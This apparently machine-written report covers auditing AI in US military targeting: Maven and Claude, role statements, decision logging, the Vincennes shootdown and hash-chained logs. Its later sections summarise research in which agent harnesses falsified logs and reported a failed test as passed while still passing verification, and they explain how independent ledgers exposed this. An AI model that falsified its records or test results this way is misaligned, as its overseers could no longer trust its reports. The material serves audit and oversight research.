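# What an Audit of AI in Lethal Military Decisions Requires

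## How AI enters a targeting decision, and what an audit is

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and how. A target can be a building, a vehicle, a radar, a person or an organisation, if it serves some function for the adversary. Armed forces have used computers for this work for decades, mostly running software that follows fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. In the past ten years, some have added artificial intelligence (AI) models, which learn from large sets of examples. These models pick out vehicles in drone video, sort candidate targets, or propose which aircraft should make a strike.

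The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform from the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to cope with drone video that analysts had been watching by eye. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) puts the footage from the Middle East at more than four million hours by 2019. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official at a conference put the number of users that September at over 100,000. Other officials there praised the platform for its speed and for the number of targets US forces had struck with its help, but neither shows how often its outputs are correct.

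### A targeting decision, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out American targeting doctrine as a cycle of six phases. Staff may run some phases at the same time, and commanders may depart from the doctrine in exceptional circumstances. The commander starts the cycle by setting the objectives, the priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. AI probably has little part in this so far. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judge that its direct use at this level is more an aspiration than a fact.

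Analysts then need intelligence about what is on the ground, and much of what Maven does happens at this stage. US Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Maven can combine drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models, which find and label objects in images, put a yellow box around each potential target. As of 2024, blue boxes marked no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Analysts review and validate the labels in the same interface, a step that CSIS calls quick and straightforward, though a quick check may also be less thorough.

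A detector draws a yellow box based on how an object looks. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates a target's physical characteristics, which a sensor can register, from its functional ones, such as what the target does and how active it is. Analysts can seldom observe function directly, so they infer it, and according to the doctrine some of that inference is speculation. A detector may correctly identify a truck in a picture without showing what the truck carries.

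Someone must then nominate the object as a candidate for attack. Staff collect intelligence, planning and legal material on it in an electronic folder, and once their work meets a set standard, the object joins a candidate list. Software can also make nominations. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag people whose patterns of daily life correlate with those of people already under suspicion. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use Maven to generate lists of targets that meet criteria such as being a radar station.

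Doctrine provides two checks on a candidate. In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the command has characterised the object correctly. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' answers do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies. In validation, a board or similar body compares the candidate with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Because vetting is optional, an auditor may find a target folder in order even though no outside agency ever examined the label that started it.

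Alongside the target lists, staff keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. It can protect only the places someone has entered on it, so doctrine calls for updating it continuously. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a Pentagon manual as saying that carelessness at this stage can, in extreme cases, lead to "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

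Estimating civilian harm and choosing a weapon belong together because the harm depends on the weapon. Specialists match weapons to the vulnerable parts of the target, and trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. Doctrine forbids deciding a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" and sends cases above a set level of concern to the Secretary of Defense or the President. At this stage, Maven uses a recommendation algorithm to propose and rank the aircraft or other assets that could make the strike. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares these assets on measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. These measures all concern getting a weapon to a location, so a ranking could be faultless on all of them even if the location were wrong.

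The joint force commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves a prioritised list of targets, and subordinate commanders assign forces to the targets. The draft list may hold more targets than the available forces can engage, so planners draw a cut line through it. A target's position on the list therefore affects whether it gets hit, and a model that ranks targets can influence that even if it finds none of them.

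A Maven user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects through the sensor feeds. Doctrine calls the sequence so far deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to put the target into a plan. When a target appears too late for that, they use dynamic targeting, in which they find it, fix its position, track it, decide and engage, usually within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know such targets in less detail. Two identical yellow boxes can therefore get very different amounts of scrutiny, depending on when they appeared.

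After a strike, staff carry out a battle damage assessment to check what the strike hit and with what effect, and they use the result in the next round of targeting. AI can help with this too. An auditor would want to know whether the same model labelled both the target and the wreckage, because a mistake in the second label could then seem to confirm a mistake in the first.

Large language models, which learn from text and can summarise, answer questions and draft plans, may enter at several of these steps. Maven gained them in late 2024 with the addition of Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. CSIS reviewed Palantir documents that list separate tools for analysing papers a user uploads, providing interactive assistants, and building new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told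 the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns across time. The language model then works from the vision model's output, so a wrong label can reach a commander in a fluent summary, without the box around the detected object that might prompt someone to check it.

The supplier can change too. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract language allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, and the Pentagon responded with a designation that obliges its vendors to remove the model from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which model, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. Saying that "Maven recommended it" therefore identifies only the platform, and an auditor still has to find out which component produced the output and which model that component was running.

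### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system. It gives people analyses, rankings and recommendations, and a person decides whether to attack. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers the range of such systems. Some only describe, for instance by classifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Others predict or prescribe, and the ICRC's example is an output that gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The ICRC holds that the legal judgement remains with people whatever the software recommends.

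Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI; some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase of targeting, while decision support can appear in any phase. The two kinds of system also differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts it and acts on it. An auditor therefore cannot estimate the harm to expect from the software's error rate alone, because it also depends on what the software's users do.

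These categories overlap in practice. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own, so changing a setting changes its category. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir that elements of the software behind Maven allow the human role to be narrowed in a similar way, so that a person approves a target and the system makes the connection from sensor to weapon. A person still makes a decision, but the ICRC warns that when software merges many formerly separate steps into one output, that person may only be left to accept or reject a finished plan. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term "decision support" because it is the common one, but they don't assume that the systems actually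 support anyone, and an auditor probably shouldn't either.

### What an audit is

An audit examines a system against stated criteria, using evidence that someone else could check. Without criteria, an examiner could describe Maven in detail and never say whether it was good enough for its task. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition of an audit. Organisations do audit their own AI, but outsiders put little trust in these audits, partly because the results are seldom shared outside the organisation.

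A system is auditable if it leaves enough evidence for an audit to reach a verdict. This requires documentation, traceable data and access to logs, so auditability depends on the organisation's habits as well as the model's design. For example, even a well-made detector is hard to audit if the unit using it deletes its logs every week.

Testing before deployment provides part of the evidence for an audit. It shows how a model performs on data the developers selected, but the data in war are different. The ICRC points out that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that no test anticipated, and that deception by adversaries quickly makes training data obsolete. Auditors review the test results, then check whether the model used in the field was the one tested, whether it processed similar data, and how it performed.

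An investigation after an incident starts from a known harm and traces its causes and the people responsible. In the case examined near the end of this report, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Investigators would ask why US forces hit that building, while auditors would ask how any model involved performs across all the sites it assessed, including those that nobody attacked. Investigators can learn a great deal from a single disaster, but they cannot calculate an error rate from it, because cases noticed because they ended badly are a skewed sample.

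Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability and transparency. Explainability, in their usage, concerns making a system's decision process understandable to humans, and transparency is the availability of information about its design, data and use. A system may be poor in both and still be auditable. Suppose an examiner has 1,000 images, the label the model gave each one, and independent proof of what each one showed. The examiner can count the wrong labels without knowing why the model went wrong. An explanation would still help, above all in judging whether an error is likely to recur, and Verma and colleagues count explainability among the things that make audits more effective. A system deserves more suspicion when its model gives a persuasive reason for every recommendation but the organisation keeps no record of what the model received, because an auditor then has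 no way to check those reasons.

An auditor has six questions to answer about a model used in a targeting decision. Public sources seldom contain the answers. Without privileged access, Nadibaidze and colleagues found it difficult to identify the precise role of such a system in any particular use of force.

1. What was the model for? A detector that counts vehicles needs a different standard from an assistant that drafts strike plans.
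2. What did it receive, and what did it return?
3. How often is it right, and on which kinds of target?
4. Can its confidence be believed? Of all the labels that carry 85%, about 85 in 100 should turn out to be correct.
5. What did people do with the output? They may have opened the image and looked for a second source, or they may have pressed a button.
6. What did it change? Perhaps the commander would have struck the same place on the same day without it.

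## Defining what the model is there to do

What counts as a correct answer depends on the model's task, so an auditor learns very little from a contractor's report that a targeting model is 95% accurate. A vehicle detector is right if there is a vehicle in the box it draws, and anyone with a sharper picture of the same spot can check. A summary of intelligence reports is right if it matches the reports, even if the reports are wrong. No single fact makes a ranking correct, so an auditor has to compare it with the commander's priorities, and two competent officers might still order the list differently. To nominate an object as a target is to make the much larger claim that it serves a military function now. In damage assessment, a model could correctly recognise a collapsed roof but miss that the communications equipment in the basement still works.

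How much error an armed force can accept also depends on the task. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that processes intelligence and one that nominates targets can make the same mistake, and that one mistake is graver only because of how the output is used. They survey military uses from face recognition to aircraft maintenance and argue that people should stop discussing "AI" as if it were one technology. For example, Clearview AI's face-recognition software raises concerns about bias and false matches. Primer's software for intercepted Russian speech raises few concerns about people's appearance, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Wood and colleagues are writing about public debate, but their point applies even more strongly to an audit, which must reach a verdict on a particular system.

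### What a role statement contains

A model role is a written statement of what a model is to do and what nobody should rely on it for. A usable role statement specifies the task, the permitted inputs, the form of the output, the conditions of use, the tolerated error, the people who rely on the model, the checks the model does not perform, and the owner of the underlying data.

The UK Ministry of Defence already has its staff write down much of this. Its directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024), requires teams to define the operating context of each AI component and communicate it to operators and to the people who own the risk. Teams must also limit the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function. The ministry reasons that nobody can expect a model to be reliable outside the context its designers had in mind, and that it will make some errors even within that context.

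The ministry requires performance targets for tolerated error that are specific to the context, and evidence for them in proportion to the risk of failure. Where a model replaces an existing method, teams must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. The error rate of the analysts who used to do the work would be a natural starting point, if it was measured.

The field for who relies on the output should contain more than a job title. When a model gives an operator "advice", the Ministry of Defence wants teams to identify the operator's other sources of information and where those came from, because this indicates how much influence the model has. An operator with no other source depends on the model almost entirely, even if the manual calls its output advisory.

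A role statement can easily omit the checks a model does not perform, since nobody builds them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He also says that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in AI tools, and so do not get them. If the role statement includes "does not check for civilian use", the officer who signs it knows that someone has to do that check. Naming the data owner likewise makes a particular person responsible for correcting a database entry that is five years out of date.

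The table gives role statements for two imaginary tools. Every figure and condition in it is an illustration.

| Field | Vehicle detector | Target-file summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find and label vehicles in drone video | Condense the documents in one target file to a single page |
| Permitted inputs | Daylight colour video from two named camera types | The documents in that file and nothing else |
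| Form of output | A box, a vehicle class and a confidence figure | Text that cites a document and its date for every statement |
| Conditions of use | Desert and farmland; not cities, snow or smoke | English-language files of up to 200 pages; not for targets that appear at short notice |
| Tolerated error | Misses at most 10 vehicles in 100; at most 5 boxes in 100 contain no vehicle | Never omits a document that contradicts the target's stated function; at most 1 statement in 200 lacks support in the document it cites |
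| Who relies on it | Image analysts, who look at every box | Staff preparing the target for validation, who also have the full file |
| Checks it does not perform | What the vehicle carries, who uses it, whether it stands in a no-strike area | Whether the documents are true or current, whether an attack would be lawful |
| Owner of underlying data | The unit that runs the drone feed | The agency that maintains the target record |

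A tester would run the detector on footage with known contents, varying the light, angle and distance and adding decoys, burnt-out hulls and farm machinery. The tester would also feed it video of a city. The role statement excludes cities, but operators will eventually fly over one, and the Ministry of Defence requires teams to define and demonstrate an appropriate response to such foreseeable inputs. The detector might show a warning or stop drawing boxes. If it carried on as before, nothing in the detector would enforce the exclusion.

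The summariser's worst failure is probably a fluent summary that omits the one document contradicting the rest. To test for this, an auditor could take a file of forty old reports describing a building as a barracks, add a short recent report that a clinic has moved in, and check whether the summary mentions the clinic and the date of that report. Wording needs a separate test. Wood and colleagues warn that language models may drop key terms from policy documents, or replace them with words that are close in ordinary meaning but different in law. The same risk applies to target files. If a summary changes "suspected command post" to "command post", it drops the word that might have prompted an analyst to look for more evidence.

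Restricting a model's inputs doesn't remove the need for these tests. IntraFind, a German company, claims that the chatbot in its iFinder search tool cannot fabricate answers because it works from an organisation's own validated data. Wood and colleagues consider the claim almost certainly false, since the model still generates likely text, which may depart from the documents.

### Conflicting accounts of Claude in the Iran campaign

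Public accounts of what Claude did inside Maven during the 2026 campaign against Iran differ enough to imply different role statements. The Washington Post, citing two unnamed people, reported that "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, adds that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Arms Control Association describes Claude and Maven as one system that can also review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes.

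Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes a much smaller role for Claude. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as an add-on that helps synchronise Maven's other modules and simplifies the operator's work, but does not directly recommend targets. It argues that Maven's components for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model, and that Palantir's AI platform offered other models before Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks. These are good reasons to think Maven could run without Claude, but weaker evidence of what Claude did once it was part of Maven.

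The language-model functions that Claude has powered in Maven vary widely. CSIS describes a policy library that helps staff with the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners, a very different task from choosing targets. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an assistant proposes courses of action to an analyst, but that was a mock-up of planned capabilities. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists AI-enabled tasks within Maven ranging from data fusion to collateral damage estimates, but does not attribute any of them to Claude. It describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear.

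Some of this disagreement may come from loose wording. The subject of the Post's sentence is Maven, and "powered by Claude" could mean that Claude picked the targets or that it turned an officer's question into a database search and wrote up the results. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Maven as powered "in part" by Claude. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, attributes recommending, locating, ranking and legally evaluating targets simply to "AI", the usage Wood and colleagues want people to give up.

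The organisations that could explain exactly how the US military uses Claude haven't done so. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon had not clarified this, and the head of US Central Command has spoken only of "a variety of advanced AI tools". Anthropic may not know. A week before the campaign, its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department. In March Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses it supports, but "operational planning" might mean a refuelling schedule or a list of buildings to bomb. In its lawsuit over the Pentagon contract, Anthropic maintains that Claude cannot safely or reliably be used for autonomous lethal warfare, which leaves open whether it is fit to rank targets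 for a person who then decides.

If the model's role isn't defined, an auditor can't tell which of its outputs are errors. Suppose an officer asks Claude for every radar station in a province. The database contains 40 entries, 8 of them out of date because the radars are gone, and Claude returns all 40. If its role was to search the database, it scored 40 out of 40, and the fault lies with whoever maintains the records. If its role was to nominate targets, it was right 32 times out of 40, and the 8 empty sites are its errors. If its role was to rank the sites, neither score is relevant, and the auditor needs the commander's priorities instead. The dispute over whether Maven should have caught the stale data behind the Minab strike also depends partly on what Maven's role was.

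The accounts of Claude's role are based on anonymous sources, a journalist's description and vendor demonstrations. An auditor with access would instead ask for the configuration records and the role statement, if there is one.

### Role drift

Even a well-written description of a model's role can become outdated as people change how they use the model. Maven's expansion beyond drone footage left a paper trail because it went through contracts and budgets, but a single unit's habits may drift without leaving any record.

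Staff could come to use the summariser in the table as a verifier, even though the software has not changed and nobody decided to change its role. At first, they read the summary and then the file. After some weeks of accurate summaries, they open the file only when something looks odd. Then someone asks the tool whether anything in the file suggests civilian use, it replies that nothing does, and the reply goes into the target folder as a check. The folder now appears to contain two pieces of evidence, but the reply adds none because it is based only on the documents that led to the nomination. If those documents are all out of date, the reply will be too.

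An auditor can check whether a model is being used outside its stated role by comparing the role statement with the questions users type. If the role is to summarise documents, a question such as "is this still a military site?" falls outside it. Another sign is a target folder that cites a summary as a source. The Ministry of Defence requires staff to re-examine how people exercise control, and who is accountable, whenever the context of use changes. This works only if somebody notices the change, so reviewing the logs periodically seems a better trigger than waiting for a unit to report itself.

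### Whether the Pentagon's buying rules require any of this

The Pentagon directs its software-intensive programmes to follow the rules of the Software Acquisition Pathway. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether those rules and the related guidance would lead a programme to plan for AI's particular needs. They invented a programme that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and took it through the planning phase. For comparison, they did the same with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

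For the targeting programme, only testing was rated explicit, and that rating depended on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The other four concerns (data, traceability, upkeep after fielding and human oversight) were rated partial. The rules do not clearly require planning documents to define where training data came from or how good its labels must be. They also do not require an oversight plan, and Lugo and Davis warn that a programme could therefore field a targeting model without documented limits on its use. The flight planner did better because the ordinary rules suit a system whose routes a reviewer can check against known fuel, weight and weather.

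The study can't establish what real programmes write down, because one analyst did all the rating, the programme was imaginary, and it covers only planning. Some programmes may do far more than the rules demand. The findings still suggest that a programme gets detailed help with testing a model, while the written limits on the model's use depend on supplementary guidance and local habit. An auditor who finds no role statement could check the test strategy next, since acceptance criteria are hard to write without some idea of the task.

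The Pentagon has a toolkit that covers part of the gap. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* prompts programme staff to ask whether they and the vendor have budgeted for data, model and system cards, which are standard descriptions of each component. Completing these cards may require facts that only the vendor has. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes a similar card and acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything relevant with the government.

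### General-purpose models

A practical objection is that fixed roles suit a vehicle detector but not a language model. Officers value an assistant like Claude because it can summarise a file, draft an order and compare two plans in one afternoon, and because they can use it in ways no one foresaw when buying it. A list of approved tasks would be out of date within weeks, and staff would ignore it in a war.

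Defining a role for each use of the model, instead of one for the whole model, removes much of this objection. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER tool runs on a large language model, but staff use it mainly to find policy documents and much less to produce text. Wood and colleagues say this narrow use avoids many of the usual problems. Similarly, each language-model function built with Maven's no-code tool could have a short role statement before its release.

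The paperwork is a burden. Kainos (2024), an IT company that worked with Britain's defence laboratory on AI ethics, found that its method suited specific use cases but that teams had to revisit the work whenever they added new ones or embedded the system in a larger product. Armed forces could limit this burden by writing full statements only for uses that contribute to a target folder. The Ministry of Defence already exempts common office tools from its directive when the resulting material carries little risk.

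The role of an open chat window is harder to define because users can type anything into it. One solution is a default rule that an answer counts as evidence for a strike only if it falls within a listed role. Staff could still ask the assistant anything, but they would have to find other support for an answer outside those roles before putting it in a target folder. For some uses, such as suggesting courses of action, it may be impossible to set a tolerated error rate because nobody can say what the correct suggestion would have been. The role statement should then include this limitation, and an auditor should decline to certify the model's accuracy for that use.

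## Recording inputs, outputs and versions so a decision can be reconstructed

A role statement covers every use of a model, so to judge one nomination an auditor also needs a record of what the model received and returned in that case, and what people did with the output. Verma and colleagues list poor logging among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI.

### One nomination, field by field

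The table contains a full record for an imaginary nomination involving the vehicle detector and the target-file summariser from the previous section. Every name, number and date is invented. The last column shows who or what wrote each entry, because a system can leave things out of its own log.

| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | N-417, opened 12 May 2030, 09:14:06 UTC | Records server |
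| Source data | Drone clip V-88, filmed 11 May 2030, fingerprint 7c1e…; target file F-310, nine documents, function of site last checked 3 June 2028 | Drone-feed server; target database |
| Prompt | "Summarise the file on Building 12", plus standing instructions, version 5 | Model server |
| Tool calls | Search file F-310 for "Building 12"; return at most 6 documents | Gateway between model and database |
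| Retrieved documents | Documents 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, each with its date and fingerprint | Target database |
| Model and software | Detector 3.2; language model build of 18 April 2030; platform 11.6 | Model server |
| Settings | Temperature 0; random seed 4417; processor type | Model server |
| Threshold | Show boxes with confidence of 0.60 or more | Platform settings file, version 9 |
| Raw output | Seven boxes: 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.66, 0.52, 0.41. Summary: "Building 12 is a suspected vehicle depot (document 2, 3 June 2028). No document reports a change of use." | Model server |
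| Screen | Five boxes, no confidence figures; full summary | Analyst's workstation |
| Later edits | 09:31:40, analyst A-22 deleted "suspected"; no reason entered | Platform |
| Reviewer's actions | In linked record R-417 | Analyst's workstation |
| Final decision | Candidate list entry C-1182; board validated it on 13 May 2030; no strike ordered | Board's own system |
| Chain values | Previous 91d0…; current 3fa8… | Records server |

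The source entry has two dates that are easy to confuse. The drone filmed the building the day before, but nobody had checked its function for almost two years. If the platform had logged only the time of the analyst's query, both pieces of evidence would look current. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole clip, so an auditor who obtains the clip later can recompute it to confirm that nobody has changed the footage.

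A tool call is a model's request for other software to do something, such as search a database, and its arguments are the details of the request. This search could return only six of the file's nine documents. Suppose it left out document 9, which reports in April 2030 that a bus company has taken over the building. The summary's claim that no document reports a change of use would then be true only of the documents the model received. An auditor who saw only the prompt and the summary would probably blame the model, although the search limit caused the error.

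Recording tool calls matters most for AI agents, which are models that take actions through other software, but draft rules for agents do not always require a record of the arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action an agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient of an email.

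The prompt entry has to include the platform's standing instructions. The analyst never sees them, and a change to one line could alter thousands of answers. The record also has to include the language model's own version, because a supplier may update the model while the platform's version number stays the same.

The threshold determines which of the detector's outputs reach a person. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a company's model that answers yes, no or "to be determined". Its record for each answer includes the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final label, so that a reviewer can reconstruct the rule as well as the score. From the figures in the table, an auditor can work out without rerunning the detector that a threshold of 0.50 would have shown six boxes and a threshold of 0.90 only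 one.

The record keeps the raw output and the screen display in separate fields because the analyst acted on what the screen showed. Someone who read only the model server's log would think the analyst knew about seven possible vehicles and how doubtful some of them were. If a language model also writes out its reasoning, that text belongs with the raw output, though it may not show what caused the answer. The record should also include the edit at 09:31, when a person removed the doubt from the model's phrase "suspected vehicle depot". A board that received only the final text might attribute the certainty to the software.

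The last link connects the nomination to the decision. It should exist for rejected candidates as well as for those that ended in strikes.

### What the tapes showed on USS Vincennes

Investigators had data of this kind after the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with some 290 people on board, on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and recorded the data on magnetic tape, but the crew had to judge what kind of aircraft each one was. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the tapes with the crew's accounts and with the ship's report from later that day.

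| | Ship's report | Tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet at missile launch, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder codes | A military code, 1100, and a civilian code, 6675 | A civilian code, 6760, only |

Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The investigators found that figure on the tapes, but the aircraft passed through that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. They concluded that the air control supervisor had remembered a real reading but placed it before the impact. Without the tapes, the agreement among several witnesses and the ship's report would have looked like strong evidence.

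The military code had a different explanation. The ship's identification supervisor read it on a separate device, which searched for replies in an area he had to move by hand. Recorded console actions indicated that he kept the search area near Bandar Abbas airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. They could test this idea because the system had recorded the operators' actions as well as the radar data.

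The investigators also could not determine what the captain and two senior officers had done at their consoles, because nobody could extract data from the display system the three used. No other ship supplied tapes, although the crew of USS Sides confirmed the climb and the civilian code. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but its number then changed to 4131. A few minutes later, an operator who selected 4474 got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. The investigators ruled out a mix-up on the data link, but the episode is a good reason never to reuse a number within a record.

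A record of a check also needs details of how someone made it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and reported that it was not listed. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones, and the flight was late. A log entry reading "schedule checked, no flight" would have been accurate but misleading because it left out these conditions.

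The tapes could not show how much the false altitude affected the captain's decision. The head of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought this report alone was unlikely to have decided the matter, given the time pressure and the unanswered warnings. The investigation found no crew negligence, but judged that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

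### Making alterations visible

The Department of Defense had the Vincennes tapes carried by courier to a naval laboratory, which signed for them and then copied them. With digital logs, a hash chain can add protection that does not depend on trusting every courier and administrator. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint, but for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find different data that give the same one. Let r_i be the i-th entry in a log, h_i the value stored with it, and || the joining of two pieces of data end to end. The chain is

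h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

with the starting value h_0 fixed in advance. Each value depends on its own entry and on the value before it, and therefore on everything earlier in the log.

In a toy version, each entry is one digit, h_0 is 3, and H is the remainder after division by 97. Joining 3 and 6 gives 36, which is already below 97, so h_1 is 36. Joining 36 and 7 gives 367, which leaves a remainder of 76, so h_2 is 76. Suppose someone then changes the second entry from 7 to 5 to hide that the threshold suppressed two boxes.

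| Entry | Original digit | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents retrieved | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 2. Boxes in raw output | 7 | 76 | 74 |
| 3. Boxes on screen | 5 | 86 | 66 |
| 4. Edits | 1 | 85 | 79 |

If the culprit changes only the digit, an auditor who recomputes the second value gets 74, but the log has 76. If the culprit also replaces 76 with 74, the mismatch moves to the third entry, which should now have the value 66 but still has 86. The change goes undetected only if the culprit recalculates every later value.

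Anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and produce a consistent false chain ending in 79. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest value held by somebody else, makes this detectable. If another organisation received the value 85 on the evening of 12 May, the rewritten log will not match it. A checkpoint also exposes the deletion of the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The toy function would be useless in practice because it has only 97 possible results, whereas the widely used SHA-256 has 2^256.

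### An intact log can still be incomplete

A hash chain protects a log as it was written, even if the log was false or incomplete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming agents in *Hearsay*. The harness, the software that runs such an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log as well. They added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its log as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

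Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, it rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies missing for this reason, or one other, in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, and each log looked complete. They also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

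Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues made small, plausible changes to 115 logs and asked readers whether someone had altered them. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the clean ones.

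A second log from a different writer worked much better. The researchers recorded every message between the harness and the model, along with the processes the agent started and the files it changed, in a ledger the harness could not write to. They then compared the two logs, counting items found only in the ledger as omissions by the harness and items found only in the harness's log as fabrications or rewrites. With the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The tests involved programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the rates may not carry over to a targeting platform, but the reason a second writer helps still applies.

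Each part of the ledger caught things the other missed. In a further experiment, the researchers made a harness report a failed software test to the model as a pass and write the same false result in its log. The record of messages also contained the false result, but the record of processes showed that the test had failed, and it exposed the deception in all 11 runs in which a test failed. Similarly, an auditor of a targeting platform would need to compare the log of what the summariser received with the target database's own log of what it sent.

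Zhao argues that a log kept by the audited party can never establish that nothing is missing from it. Two versions of the same month could produce identical logs, with the same signatures and the same hash chain. In one, a person approved every nomination. In the other, the same events took place, plus one nomination that nobody approved and that the platform left out of its log. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so cannot conclude that every nomination was approved. The auditor also needs what Zhao calls coverage, which is evidence from an independent record that would show any action the log omits.

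Zhao gives an invented example of a firm whose agent sends emails and which says that a person approves every external one. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which other staff run, shows four. The fourth could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so Zhao leaves the verdict on it open until another record identifies the sender. In targeting, the candidate list is the natural counterpart to the gateway, provided that every nomination must pass through it and another office keeps it.

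The second condition concerns approval. A confirmation for one of the emails appears in the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, that email is enough to refute the firm's claim. Zhao's rule requires an approval to specify the arguments of the action it covers. For a nomination, these would include the coordinates and the exact version of the target file. If a reviewer approved N-417 at 09:25 and analyst A-22 deleted "suspected" at 09:31, the approval does not cover the edited text.

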